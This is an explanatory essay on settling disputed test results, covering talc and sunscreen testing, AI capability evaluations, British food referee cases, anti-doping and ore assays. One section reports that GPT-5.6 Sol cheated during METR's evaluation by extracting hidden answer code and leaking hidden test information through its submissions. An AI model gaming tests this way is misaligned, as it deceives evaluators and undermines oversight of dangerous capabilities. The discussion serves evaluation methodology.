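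Contamination is a real possibility, and the company's own testing provided an example. One of the laboratories it hired prepared five samples in a spare room, and three tested positive for asbestos. According to Johnson & Johnson's *15 New Tests from the Same Bottle of Johnson's Baby Powder* (2019), the laboratory traced the asbestos to a portable air conditioner and found none in samples prepared in its usual room. Stray fibres can easily produce a positive result, particularly when the limit of detection is one fibre, but this example isn't evidence that AMA's samples were contaminated.

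It also shows a bias that can enter when a company investigates its own tests. The company concluded that laboratories should investigate any positive result. But if they look for mistakes only in positive results, they will correct false positives without finding the fibres that tests missed.

A laboratory can check for contamination by processing a blank, a sample of talc believed to be clean, alongside the real ones. AMA Analytical Services did this when it tested another Johnson & Johnson sample that spring, and found no asbestos in either. A clean blank makes a steady source of contamination unlikely, though it doesn't rule out an occasional stray fibre. AMA also processed talc to which it had added asbestos, which shows whether analysts can detect it.

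Financial pressure probably does not explain AMA's finding, because its laboratory director, Andreas Saldivar, had worked since 2017 as a paid expert witness for Johnson & Johnson. His earlier work had helped the company. In 2010 AMA tested 34 talc products for the FDA and found no asbestos, but it examined 102 samples in a single day, spending less than five minutes on each. Other experts told Reuters that they need between half an hour and a day per sample. Saldivar acknowledged examining less talc than others did, and agreed that examining more would make the test more sensitive. FDA's *Talc* gives different reasons for caution about the survey, noting that it covered few products and that only four of nine talc suppliers had sent samples.

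The United States still has no compulsory method for testing talc in cosmetics for asbestos, so each side in a dispute like that of 2019 can defend its own. A 2022 law ordered the FDA to set one, and in December 2024 the agency proposed that cosmetics makers test their talc and keep records. It withdrew the proposal in November 2025 after receiving 49 comments. FDA's *Testing Methods for Detecting and Identifying Asbestos in Talc-Containing Cosmetic Products; Withdrawal* (2025) lists the objections, which included disagreement with other agencies' definitions of asbestos and doubts about whether the FDA could treat a cosmetic containing any amount of asbestos as adulterated. The law still requires a rule, but Mondaq's *Cosmetics Under The Microscope* describes the timing of a new proposal as unknown.

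### Eight results for one sunscreen

In June 2025 the Australian consumer group CHOICE published tests of 20 sunscreens, 16 of which fell short of the sun protection factor (SPF) on their labels. Ultra Violette's Lean Screen had the lowest result, an SPF of 4 against the 50+ on its label. Surprised by this, CHOICE sent a different batch to a laboratory in Germany, which measured an SPF of 5. A sunscreen with an SPF of 50 lets through about 2% of the ultraviolet light that burns skin, whereas one with an SPF of 4 lets through 25%.

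Ultra Violette at first suggested human error or a mix-up of samples, according to Which?, CHOICE's British counterpart. Personal Care Insights' *Multiple sunscreens pulled from shelves after SPF tests fall short* reports that the company also called the result "scientifically impossible" and later suggested that moving the product into other containers had affected the result. These explanations were reasonable to check after one bad result, but they became much less plausible after a second laboratory tested a second batch, because a similar accident would have had to happen twice.

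Ultra Violette's *Lean Screen SPF 50+ Testing Results* (2025) reported that a new test at an independent laboratory supported the 50+ rating. The company then commissioned further tests, and in August it disclosed eight results: 4, 10, 21, 26, 33, 60, 61 and 64. SBS's *Ultra Violette pulls Lean Screen sunscreen from shelves* quotes the company as calling the variability "atypical". On 22 August 2025, the company recalled every batch in consultation with the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's medicines regulator.

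Three of the eight results support the label. If each new test had the same three-in-eight chance of a result above 50, a company that ran three tests would have a 76% chance of at least one result it could advertise. One good published result is therefore weak evidence unless readers know how many tests the company ran. Ultra Violette deserves some credit for publishing all eight, though by then CHOICE had made the problem hard to ignore.

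Some of the spread comes from testing on people. A technician applies a measured layer of sunscreen to the backs of 10 to 20 volunteers and uses a lamp to expose small patches of skin to increasing doses of light. The next day an observer judges the lowest dose that reddened the skin, with and without sunscreen. If the protected skin took 50 times the dose to redden, the SPF is 50. People's skin reacts differently, lamps differ, and faint redness is a matter of judgement. With more volunteers, the differences between people tend to average out. But a laboratory whose technician spreads the cream badly, or whose observer tends to miss faint redness, will make the same mistake on every volunteer.

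High ratings are also sensitive to gaps in the layer. Suppose a cream gives SPF 50 where it covers the skin, but 10% of the skin is bare. The bare skin lets through all the light that falls on it and the covered skin lets through 2%, so nearly 12% gets through in total, which is an SPF of about 8. A small fault in spreading or mixing can cause a large drop. Even so, differences between volunteers would hardly explain a range from 4 to 64. Either the batches differed, at least one laboratory made a serious error, or both.

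Suspicion fell on the manufacturer and on the laboratory behind the original rating, and Ultra Violette stopped working with both. Beauty Independent identifies the laboratory as Princeton Consumer Research and cites an investigation by ABC News in Australia, which found that the laboratory had conducted at least eight of the original SPF tests. That is a good reason to repeat the laboratory's tests, but it doesn't show that the laboratory did anything wrong, because a laboratory that tests a large share of sunscreens would appear often in any list of failures. It would be more informative to compare the share of its ratings that retesting confirms with the share for other laboratories.

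The TGA found that other brands used the same base formula as Lean Screen. Castles (2025) reported in *Aussie regulator says don't buy these sunscreens* that by October the TGA was advising people to find alternatives to 21 products. The regulator is also reviewing the test. Mamamia quotes the TGA as exploring methods "that may be more reliable", including in vitro ones, which measure sunscreen in the laboratory without volunteers. These methods would remove the variation between people's skin, but a technician would still have to spread the sunscreen evenly.

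### Getting a model to show what it can do

When an evaluator tests a model for a dangerous ability, a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator did not bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do in a test, including writing clear instructions, providing suitable tools and allowing enough time and computing power. A low score after weak elicitation is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

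A model's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that lets it run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 by itself on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and 91.9 when OpenAI let it hand parts of the work to other agents. The previous model, GPT-5.5, had scored 88.0, so changing the set-up raised the score about four times as much as changing the model. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.6 Sol without other agents would have underestimated what a customer could get from it.

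The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model completes a task in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Which figure is relevant depends on the risk. Someone writing malicious software can run each version and keep the one that works, so ten attempts may be a realistic allowance. Someone making a dangerous substance may have no safe way to check which of ten recipes is right, so the single-attempt rate is more relevant.

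A company wants elicitation to produce the highest score when it advertises a model, but it benefits from a low score when it argues that the model is too weak to be dangerous. An evaluator could guard against this by using at least the strongest set-up the company uses in its own publicity. OpenAI did help METR with its set-up for GPT-5.6 Sol by providing a guide for outside assessors on the scaffold of its coding tool, Codex.

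### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure of a model's ability is the time horizon. METR gives the model software tasks and records or estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. A model with a time horizon of 12 hours should have an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 12 hours, though the model may finish much faster.

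METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula. If h is the 50% time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the length of task at which the model succeeds with probability p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% reliability, the bracket becomes one quarter. With h at 12 hours, the 80% horizon is three hours if β is 1, but only 45 minutes if success falls off more gradually and β is 0.5. Two models with the same headline figure can therefore differ widely in how far a user could rely on them.

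In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in this way, and the model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with its usual scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR worked out the time horizon under three treatments of these attempts:

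| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated | The model could have done the task honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining tasks are a fair sample |

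The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. The gap is wide partly because METR has few very long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so reclassifying a few attempts at the longest tasks can move the whole upper end of the curve.

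None of the three assumptions is reliable. A model may cheat because it cannot solve the task or because cheating is quicker. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, and it could bias the result, since a model may well cheat most where the honest solution is hardest. METR concluded that none of the figures was a robust measurement. It added that its prompts and the wording of its tasks could affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have seen less cheating.

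METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other test scores and on the long-term trend in what models can do. This judgement was probably reasonable, but it is weaker than a measurement. The scores came from OpenAI, whose model METR was assessing, and a trend in earlier models is of little use for detecting a model that departs from it.

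METR published all three estimates, so readers could see how much the result depended on its rule. If it had applied the rule mechanically and reported only 11.3 hours, the result would have looked precise and unremarkable. The cheating was also evidence, because a model that can find hidden answers in a test may be able to get around restrictions elsewhere.

### The criticism of time horizons

Critics had objected to METR's method well before this evaluation. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the tasks are too artificial and the human completion times too unreliable to support any meaningful conclusion. A computer can score every task, few tasks punish a single mistake, and none involves working with other people or agents. In METR's original study, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the "messier" half of the tasks, which METR considered closer to real work.

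The human times came from engineers whom METR recruited mainly through its staff's professional networks. Witkin calculates that there were about three successful attempts per task. METR paid them by the hour, which may have given some a reason to work slowly, although it also offered bonuses for speed. In a separate comparison on METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the recruits. If the human times are too long, a model that matches them looks more capable than it is. Witkin adds that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty about the human times.

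*How to game the METR plot* objects that METR had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, the range of the leading models' time horizons during 2025. A developer could therefore raise its score noticeably by getting better at a handful of tasks. Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, rejects the idea of measuring a task's difficulty by the time a person needs to complete it.

METR did not comment on Witkin's article before publication, but its researchers have answered many of these points elsewhere. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, by one of the original study's main authors, concedes that the tasks differ from real work, that top engineers would be faster than the recruits, and that the estimates are imprecise. It adds that the human times may be too short, because METR left out people who failed a task, and counting their hours would have made the tasks look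 longer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

METR's main defence is that the trend matters more than any one figure. Its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even sizeable errors in the human times would hardly change its estimate of how quickly time horizons double. Witkin replies that the errors may vary with task length, because expertise may save much more time on long tasks than on short ones. METR accepts part of this criticism. The times for most of its longer tasks are estimates, not measurements of human attempts, and if those estimates are systematically wrong, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

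I think METR has the stronger argument about the long-run trend, because time horizons have grown by far more than any plausible error in the human times. But that is little help in an audit, where the auditor has to decide whether one particular model is above or below a threshold. That decision depends on the exact figure, which METR itself advises against relying on. If the human times are too long, the error is at least the safer kind, because it makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

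Smaller decisions in the analysis also change the result. Until March 2026, METR's calculation wrongly included a penalty that skewed the fitted curve. Correcting it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's summary in PulseAugur's *METR clarifies AI time horizon metric*. METR explains that such choices matter more as models approach the limit of what its tasks can measure, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said models were close to that limit even on its enlarged collection of tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Longer tasks would help, but METR has found it very expensive to create tasks and time people on them.

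### What to fix in advance and what a company may dispute

A tester who settles the method after seeing some of the results can steer the outcome without meaning to. Before starting, the tester should write down:

- what counts as a finding, including awkward cases such as a cluster of fibres or a model that cheats;
- the method, its limit of detection, and the amount of material or number of trials;
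- for an AI model, the scaffold, tools, instructions, computing and attempts allowed;
- the controls, such as a blank sample, or a task that the model is known to be able to do;
- which results would refute the company's claim, and which would be inconclusive;
- how many tests there will be, with a commitment to publish every result;
- when to repeat a test, with the same rule for welcome and unwelcome results.

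No evaluator can foresee every way a model might cheat, so the plan should name one scoring rule as the default and require the evaluator to publish any alternatives that would change the conclusion. For a dangerous ability, I would treat a result as inconclusive when reasonable scoring rules produce scores on both sides of the threshold. The company would then have to keep its safeguards until a better test settles the question.

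After an unfavourable result, the company may fairly ask whether the tester followed the plan and whether the sample was genuine. Johnson & Johnson's email to the FDA on the day of its recall is a good model, because each request in it could have exposed a specific mistake without requiring the FDA to accept the company's explanation first. The company asked for 75 grams of powder from the original bottle, access to the bottle to check its authenticity, evidence that the seals had been intact, and the chain-of-custody records. It also asked for AMA's written procedures and any tests for asbestos in the rooms where staff had handled the powder.

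An AI company could similarly ask for the model's settings and the transcripts of failed tests, and point out a broken task or a wrongly graded answer. If the evaluator must keep its questions secret, a third party could examine the disputed ones. The evaluator should then look for the same fault in the tests that the model passed, since a broken task can make a model look safer than it is as well as more dangerous.

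The company has a much weaker case if it objects to something it accepted beforehand, such as the number of attempts or the rule on cheating. It may still be right, since both sides can agree to a bad rule. But it should have to show why the rule produces a misleading result, and the original result should stay on the record alongside any new one.

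## How a second test settles a disagreement

A company that disputes a result usually asks for another test, and the second result rarely matches the first exactly. Somebody then has to decide whether the two results conflict and, if they do, which one counts. British food regulators, anti-doping bodies and metal traders all set the rules for this decision before the first measurement.

### When two results conflict

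Two careful laboratories testing the same paprika will get slightly different figures, because their instruments, chemicals and staff differ. The reproducibility limit, R, is the largest difference to expect between them 95 times in 100, provided that they test identical material by the same method:

R = 1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.8s

Here s is the standard deviation between laboratories, which researchers estimate by sending portions of the same material to many of them. The √2 accounts for the variation in both results, which makes their difference vary more than either one alone. In a bell-shaped distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 401/2006*, a European law on testing food for mould toxins, uses the same formula with 1.96 × √2 rounded to 2.8.

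If s is 0.4 mg/kg for the contaminant in the paprika, R is 1.1 mg/kg. Results of 10.2 and 11.0 mg/kg differ by 0.8, which is less than R, so they do not conflict. If the second result were 11.6 instead, the difference would be 1.4, which is more than R. Ordinary variation would seldom produce a difference that large, so either one of the laboratories has probably made a mistake or the two portions were not the same.

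The reproducibility limit (R) can't show which of two laboratories is wrong. A draft standard for fuels from ISO (2025), the international standards body, takes the average of their results as the accepted value if they differ by no more than R. If they differ by more, it treats both results as suspect, and each laboratory has to obtain at least three more results.

More tests in the same laboratory help only a little, because a badly calibrated instrument will be wrong by the same amount each time. If repeat tests within one laboratory normally agree to within 0.5 mg/kg, and two laboratories each average four results, the permitted difference between their results falls only from 1.1 to about 1.0 mg/kg.

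Laboratories also disagree more, in relative terms, about very small amounts. The European regulation recommends a standard deviation between laboratories of about 11% at 10 mg/kg and 22% below 0.12 mg/kg. Britain's limit for aflatoxin B1, a cancer-causing mould toxin, is 2 micrograms per kilogram in rice. At that level, 22% gives an R of about 1.2, so one laboratory could report 1.5 and another 2.6 without either making a mistake.

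The formula would not have settled the disputes over sunscreen and talc, in which laboratories tested different batches or used different methods.

### What a legal limit adds

If the legal limit is 10 mg/kg, results of 9.7 and 10.3 agree within measurement error, but the importer passes on the first and fails on the second. Results of 10.2 and 11.6 differ by more than that error, but both are over the limit, so the importer may gain nothing by proving one of them wrong.

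A result slightly over the limit may not prove a breach, because the true value could be under it. Under ISO's rule, a buyer's single result shows a breach with 95% confidence only if it exceeds the limit by more than 0.59R. In the paprika example this margin is 0.65, so 11.0 would show a breach and 10.2 would not. The marine insurer West P&I warns ship operators of this in *Why precision data matters*, for fuel samples that test slightly over the limit.

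The average of two laboratories' results needs a smaller margin, 0.42R, because their errors partly cancel. The average of 10.2 and 11.0 is 10.6, which is more than the required 0.47 over the limit, so the two results together prove a breach, although one of them could not have done so alone.

These margins give the seller the benefit of the doubt. A regulator more worried about consumers could reverse them and accept the paprika only if a single result was below 9.35. A single result between 9.35 and 10.65 cannot prove whether the paprika meets the limit, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. ISO also designed its rules for products that are the same throughout, as fuel normally is, and advises careful investigation before applying them to products that may not be.

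### The third part of the sample

Britain has had an official referee for food disputes since 1875. The referee, the Government Chemist, is a public office, but its scientists work for LGC, a laboratory company that the government privatised in 1996. The science ministry funds the role, and a panel drawn from regulators, industry, consumer bodies and universities oversees it.

Under *The Food Safety (Sampling and Qualifications) (England) Regulations 2013*, an officer who takes a food sample divides it into three parts in case the result is disputed, and seals them in containers where necessary. One part goes to the owner of the food, who may have any laboratory test it. Another goes to the public analyst, who tests food for the local authority. The officer keeps the third for the Government Chemist, who acts as referee in a dispute. If dividing the sample is impractical or would spoil the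 analysis, the officer submits all of it to the analyst, leaving none for the referee.

A dispute normally means that the public analyst and the owner's laboratory have reached different results. Elahi (2024), in *Preventing miscarriages of justice*, lists reasons why cases never reach the referee. Some businesses don't test their part of the sample, and others lose it, throw it away or ask their laboratory for the wrong analysis. Poor labelling or missing paperwork can also break the chain of custody. A business therefore can't dispute the official result merely because it dislikes it. It may still get a second expert opinion if it has other evidence, such as a certificate issued before export. The Government Chemist's *Submit a second expert opinion sample* gives the usual price as £1,500 plus tax.

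The authority, the owner or a court can call for the referee. The usual fee is £250 plus tax. According to the Government Chemist's guidance, the quoted fee typically covers only 5% of the cost, and public money pays most of the rest. In a prosecution, the officer must send the third part of the sample to the referee if the accused asks, but may refuse if the accused will not pay the fee. Even a small importer can probably afford the fee, and the public may save money overall because, as Food Safety News' *GMOs and mycotoxins on Government Chemist's radar* (2023) reports, settling a dispute this way avoids court hearings and trials.

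### How the referee tests it

The referee's scientists typically analyse the sample three times on each of three days. Comparing results from the same day shows how much the method varies within a session, and comparing results across days shows whether a fresh calibration or a new batch of chemicals shifts the result. The scientists also test a blank to see whether anything else in the food could mimic the contaminant.

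The scientists then add a known amount of the contaminant to clean material and measure how much they recover. If they recover only 90%, they know the method reads low and can correct for it. Where possible, they also analyse a certified reference material, whose content is established. If they get the wrong answer for the reference material, they have reason to distrust their answer for the sample.

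A second scientist witnesses the significant steps, and somebody checks every figure copied from one record to another. Statisticians examine the data independently. A qualified person reviews the draft certificate before the Government Chemist or the deputy countersigns it. Both sides receive a copy and are then asked whether they thought the service was independent. The process takes at least a couple of weeks.

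The referee also tries to use more than one technique. In 2015 British authorities recalled ground cumin after tests suggested that it contained almond, which can endanger people with an allergy. Walker (2016), in *Government Chemist Programme Referee Cases Update*, reports that three commercial test kits put the almond in one cumin sample at 11.1, 1.4 and 3.3 mg/kg. The kits used antibodies, which also react to almond's close relatives. A DNA test then found mahaleb, a spice made from cherry seeds, and a search for protein fragments unique to almond found none. The protein that the kits detected therefore probably came from mahaleb. The same combination of techniques confirmed that a paprika sample did contain almond.

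### What the referee found

In one dispute over mānuka honey, the public analyst reported two antibiotics, at 10 ± 5 and 18 ± 9 micrograms per kilogram, while the importer's laboratory found less than 5 of each. The referee used a method that could detect 0.1 of one and 0.26 of the other. According to *Review of Referee Cases* (Hancock, 2021), 19 of the referee's 20 results were below those limits and one was 1.7. The referee found no technical reason for the odd result and treated it as an artefact. Even 1.7 was far below what the public analyst had reported, and the honey passed.

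In a case referred by the importer, frozen okra failed because of the pesticide acephate. The Government Chemist (2025) measured 0.021 mg/kg, with an uncertainty range of 0.013 to 0.030. The whole range was above the limit of 0.01, so the importer could not argue that measurement error explained the failure.

A referee can also discover that the laboratories tested different material. FoodNavigator's *Illegal dyes and jelly mini-cups back on Government Chemist radar* (2016) describes a case in which the public analyst found slightly more than the permitted 500 micrograms per kilogram of an illegal dye in palm oil, and the importer's laboratory found slightly less. The referee measured between 366 and 418. It then noticed that the official sample appeared to consist of three separate bottles, which might not have held the same oil, so all three laboratories could have been right about the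 bottle they received.

Unevenness is a particular problem with mould toxins, because a few mouldy figs can contaminate a sample even when the rest are clean. In a 2023 case reported by the Government Chemist, three laboratory samples of dried figs contained 8.3, 0.2 and less than 0.1 micrograms of aflatoxin B1 per kilogram. The consignment failed because the first sample exceeded the limit of 6. Laboratories grind such food with water before testing it, in this case using one and a half times as much water as fig. An analyst who forgot to correct for the water would have reported 3.3 instead of 8.3 and passed the figs. *Why do labs get it wrong* (Walker, 2020) includes this mistake among its examples of errors from past cases.

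Some disputes end before the referee's test. An official laboratory reported 0.08 mg/kg of a pesticide in passion fruit, then found a calculation error before the third part of the sample had reached the referee. It reissued the result as "not detected". An audited organisation can't count on this, but a laboratory has good reason to recheck its work if it knows another laboratory will check it.

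More careful measurement does not always settle a disagreement. A public analyst identified squid sold as New Zealand arrow squid as an Argentine species, and the retailer's laboratory disagreed. The referee compared the squid's DNA with two public databases, and in both the two kinds tied as the best match. Walker concluded that the data then available justified both laboratories' findings. In his 2016 talk he quoted US Supreme Court justice Robert Jackson's remark about the court, "we are infallible only because we are final". A referee's decision can end a dispute without establishing the truth, and the referee should say so when that happens.

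### How often the referee backs each side

*Referee cases* (Walker, 2018) reports that the referee upheld the public analyst in about 70% of cases and the business in 29% in the programme that ran from 2014 to 2017. In 2016, FoodNavigator put the public analyst's share higher, at between 75% and 85%. The number of cases is small, with only 14 in 2015, so a few decisions can change the percentages considerably.

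These figures are good evidence that the referee does not simply protect the government, which pays for most of the work. *Review of Referee Cases* (Hancock, 2023) reports that in nine tests of Chinese rice products for genetically modified material, the referee failed five and passed four, although the official laboratories had failed all nine. The figures do not mean that 29% of official food tests are wrong, because businesses dispute only some results, presumably those they have the best chance of overturning.

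Businesses can use the referee only if they know it exists and officials take samples. Cases dropped to one in 2023. The Government Chemist's possible explanations included less sampling by local authorities and less awareness in the industry. Its review for 2024 describes six cases. The Food Standards Agency's *Post Implementation Review of the Food Safety (Sampling and Qualifications) (England) Regulations* (2025) recommended keeping the sampling rules but reported concern about the shrinking number of public analysts.

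### The athlete's second bottle

Anti-doping officials divide an athlete's urine between two sealed bottles, A and B. The laboratory opens only the A bottle at first. If it finds a banned substance, the athlete may ask for a test of the B sample and may attend the opening and analysis, or send a representative. An athlete who waives the B test can be found guilty on the A sample alone. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, if the B sample does not confirm the finding, the anti-doping body cannot rely on the A result and must lift any provisional suspension based on it.

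The same laboratory normally tests both bottles. The second test protects an athlete against accidents that affect one bottle, such as a mix-up or contamination during the first test. If these accidents produced a false positive in one clean sample in 1,000, and affected the two bottles independently, both would test positive only once in a million. But if the laboratory's method misidentifies a permitted substance as a banned one, the B sample will probably produce the same error. An athlete who suspects the method needs a different laboratory or an expert who can challenge the data.

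Requiring two positives also lets some guilty athletes escape. A test that detects a drug in 90% of the samples containing it would detect it in both bottles 81% of the time, if its misses were independent. Sports authorities accept this because a false finding can end a career. An unconfirmed result doesn't prove that an athlete has never doped. In 2006 the American sprinter Marion Jones was cleared when a B sample did not confirm a positive test for the hormone EPO, and a year later she admitted having taken steroids around the time of the 2000 Olympics. Her admission concerned a different drug and period, so it does not show that the A result was right.

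### The umpire in a metal sale

Mines sell smelters concentrate, which is ore with much of the waste rock removed, at a price that depends on how much metal it contains. In 10,000 tonnes of copper concentrate, a difference of half a percentage point in copper content amounts to 50 tonnes of copper, worth $500,000 at $10,000 a tonne, so neither side would leave the measurement to the other.

The contract usually lets both sides watch the sampling. They seal one part of the sample for the seller, one for the buyer and one for an umpire, an independent laboratory named in the contract or chosen by a method it sets out. Each side analyses its own part. They exchange results at the same time, so that neither can adjust its figure after seeing the other's. If the results differ by no more than an agreed splitting limit, the sale goes ahead using the average. Otherwise the umpire tests the third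 part.

If a seller reports 25.6% copper and the buyer reports 25.1%, the results differ by more than a splitting limit of 0.3 percentage points and go to the umpire. Under one common rule, the middle of the three results is final, and the side further from the umpire's result pays for the umpire's assay. If the umpire finds 25.5%, that figure is final and the buyer pays. If the seller had exaggerated and reported 26.0%, the final figure would still be 25.5%, but the seller would pay because its result would be further from the umpire's.

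Under other contracts, the final figure is the average of the umpire's result and the nearer party's. In the same example, the honest seller would be paid for 25.55%. A seller who reported 25.8% would still be nearer to the umpire than the buyer and would be paid for 25.65%, so this rule rewards a modest exaggeration. The choice of rule can therefore affect how honestly each side reports.

### What AI evaluations lack

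All three systems keep part of the original sample, work to an agreed method or common laboratory standards, choose in advance who will do the deciding test, and have a rule for what happens after the result. AI evaluations generally do none of these things.

| | British food | Sport | Metal trade | AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained sample | Third part, kept by the officer | Sealed B bottle, kept by the laboratory | Sealed part for the umpire | The company holds the model and may change or retire it |
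| Method | Set by law for some tests, otherwise chosen by the referee | Common standards for accredited laboratories | Agreed in the contract | Each evaluator largely chooses its own |
| Who does the deciding test | Government Chemist | Usually the first laboratory | An umpire chosen under the contract | Nobody named beforehand |
| Outcome | Referee's certificate goes to both sides | Unconfirmed finding falls | Formula sets the price and who pays | No general rule |

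A retained sample ought to be easier to arrange in AI than in food, because a model, unlike a food sample, can be copied exactly. The developer could store the checkpoint for a year after an audit and give its hash to an outsider on the day of the first test. In a dispute, the referee could check that the stored file matched the hash. The evaluator would also have to keep its questions, scaffold, settings and transcripts. Many disputes are about how to score an answer, and for those the referee would need only the transcripts, since an answer can be rescored without running the model again.

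Agreeing on a method is harder. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. A second evaluator with a different rule could have contradicted METR without either making an error, and a referee could not have settled the disagreement by measuring more carefully. Food law has the same difficulty when its wording is vague. It bans certain additives in small jelly cups of a "firm" consistency, because children have choked on these jellies, but does not define "firm". In one case the referee had to devise its own tests of size, strength and solubility, and decided that 60% of the jellies it examined met the definition.

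The government institutes are the most obvious referees, since they don't sell their services to the developers. But they rely on developers' cooperation, and an institute that ran the first test should not referee a dispute about it. The evaluator, the company and the referee would also need to agree which side an inconclusive deciding test would count against. When the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it should count against the company, because a wrong reassurance could harm people who had no part in the agreement.

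### Comparing two AI test results

One evaluator sends a model 200 dangerous requests and it wrongly complies with 12 of them, or 6%. Another evaluator sends 200 and counts 22 failures, or 11%. The second rate is nearly double the first, and a company would certainly prefer to quote the 6%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 200 + 0.11 × 0.89 / 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

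With a standard error of 2.8 points, chance would produce gaps of up to about 5.5 points (1.96 × 2.8) 95 times in 100, so it could explain the actual gap of 5 points. But the results are also compatible with a true gap of about 10 points, so they don't prove that the evaluators agree. Four times as many trials would halve the standard error, and a 5-point gap would then be a clear conflict.

If both evaluators used the same 200 requests, they could compare results request by request and detect a conflict that the totals don't show. With the same totals, the model might have failed on ten requests in both tests, on two only in the first and on 12 only in the second. The ten shared failures are no help in explaining the difference. If the two tests were equally severe, the other 14 should divide roughly evenly, and a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

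If the company had promised a failure rate below 10%, it would pass one test and fail the other. Pooling the results gives 34 failures in 400, or 8.5%, but the true rate could still be as high as about 10.8%, so the two tests together would not prove that the company had kept its promise.

The standard error also covers only random variation within each test. It leaves out differences between evaluators' scaffolds, settings and graders, which are equivalent to differences between laboratories. If those differences alone had a standard deviation of 3 points, two evaluators running 200 trials each could differ by up to 10 points without a real conflict, and by about 8 even with unlimited trials. Calculating a proper reproducibility limit for an AI test requires knowing that standard deviation, and measuring it requires many evaluators to run the same test on the same model.

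### Joint tests by government institutes

In November 2024, government institutes from the US, Britain and Singapore reported a joint trial for the new International Network of AI Safety Institutes. All three tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published. The tests covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model made things up when it was supposed to rely on a given text. The institutes found that small differences in method could affect the results, as could techniques for making a model run more efficiently. Two evaluators can therefore disagree even when they start from the same published model.

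The network's second exercise, in 2025, tested models in ten languages and compared an AI grader's verdicts with those of human graders. The two disagreed often enough that the institutes advised keeping people involved in the grading. A third exercise that year tested AI agents.

These exercises were meant to improve methods and did not produce a reproducibility limit. The American and British institutes also examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together in late 2024, but much of that work consisted of complementary tests, which reveal little about whether two institutes would get the same result from the same test.

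For some food tests, the European regulation requires valid results from at least eight laboratories before a joint trial can establish that a method works. A comparable trial in AI could use a model with published weights, which evaluators could run without any developer's permission.

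## How opposing bodies contest a finding in sport and industry

A referee can settle a disagreement about how much copper is in a load of ore. But an organisation that dislikes a finding often disputes something else, such as whether the auditor asked the right question, and no further measurement will settle that. The objections mostly concern five things:

- The sample: the auditor tested the wrong material, or somebody altered it on the way. Chain-of-custody records can answer this, and so can a test of a retained sample.
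- The method: the test cannot support the conclusion, or the auditor broke the rules for carrying it out. A repeat by a different method is usually the best answer.
- The auditor's independence: the auditor had a reason to favour one side. This is grounds for checking the evidence more carefully, but a biased auditor can still be right.
- The scope: the auditor answered a narrower question than the one in dispute. Only more work can answer this, however good the original report was.
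- The right to publish: one side saw or changed the report before the other did, or readers cannot see the evidence behind it. Releasing the drafts and the data would show whether this affected the conclusions.

An oil company, a cycling federation and the world's anti-doping regulator each commissioned a review of a dispute in which it had a stake.

### Oil in the Brent Spar

The Brent Spar was a 14,500-tonne floating buoy in the North Sea, where Shell stored crude oil until tankers collected it. Shell no longer needed it, and in 1995 the British government backed the company's plan to sink it in the deep Atlantic. Shell estimated that 53 tonnes of oil and similar hydrocarbons remained on board. The environmental group Greenpeace objected that this estimate was based on few samples and a good deal of guesswork, according to Times Higher Education's *Water and troubled oil*.

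Greenpeace activists occupied the Brent Spar buoy and took samples. They lowered containers down the vent pipes that led to the storage tanks and brought up oil, although Shell said the tanks were full of seawater. Greenpeace concluded that oil filled the top 60 feet of the 300-foot tanks and estimated the total at 5,500 tonnes. Motorists in several European countries boycotted Shell's petrol, and in June 1995 the company gave up its plan. It then hired Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian inspection and certification body, to make an inventory of what was on board, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Study scheduled to check materials aboard Brent spar* (1995) reported.

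Greenpeace discovered its mistake while corresponding with DNV. The containers had probably collected oil trapped in the pipes above the tanks, rather than from the tanks themselves. "We didn't take account of the length of the vent pipes," a Greenpeace scientist told The Independent. In September Peter Melchett, the executive director of Greenpeace UK, apologised to Shell in a letter.

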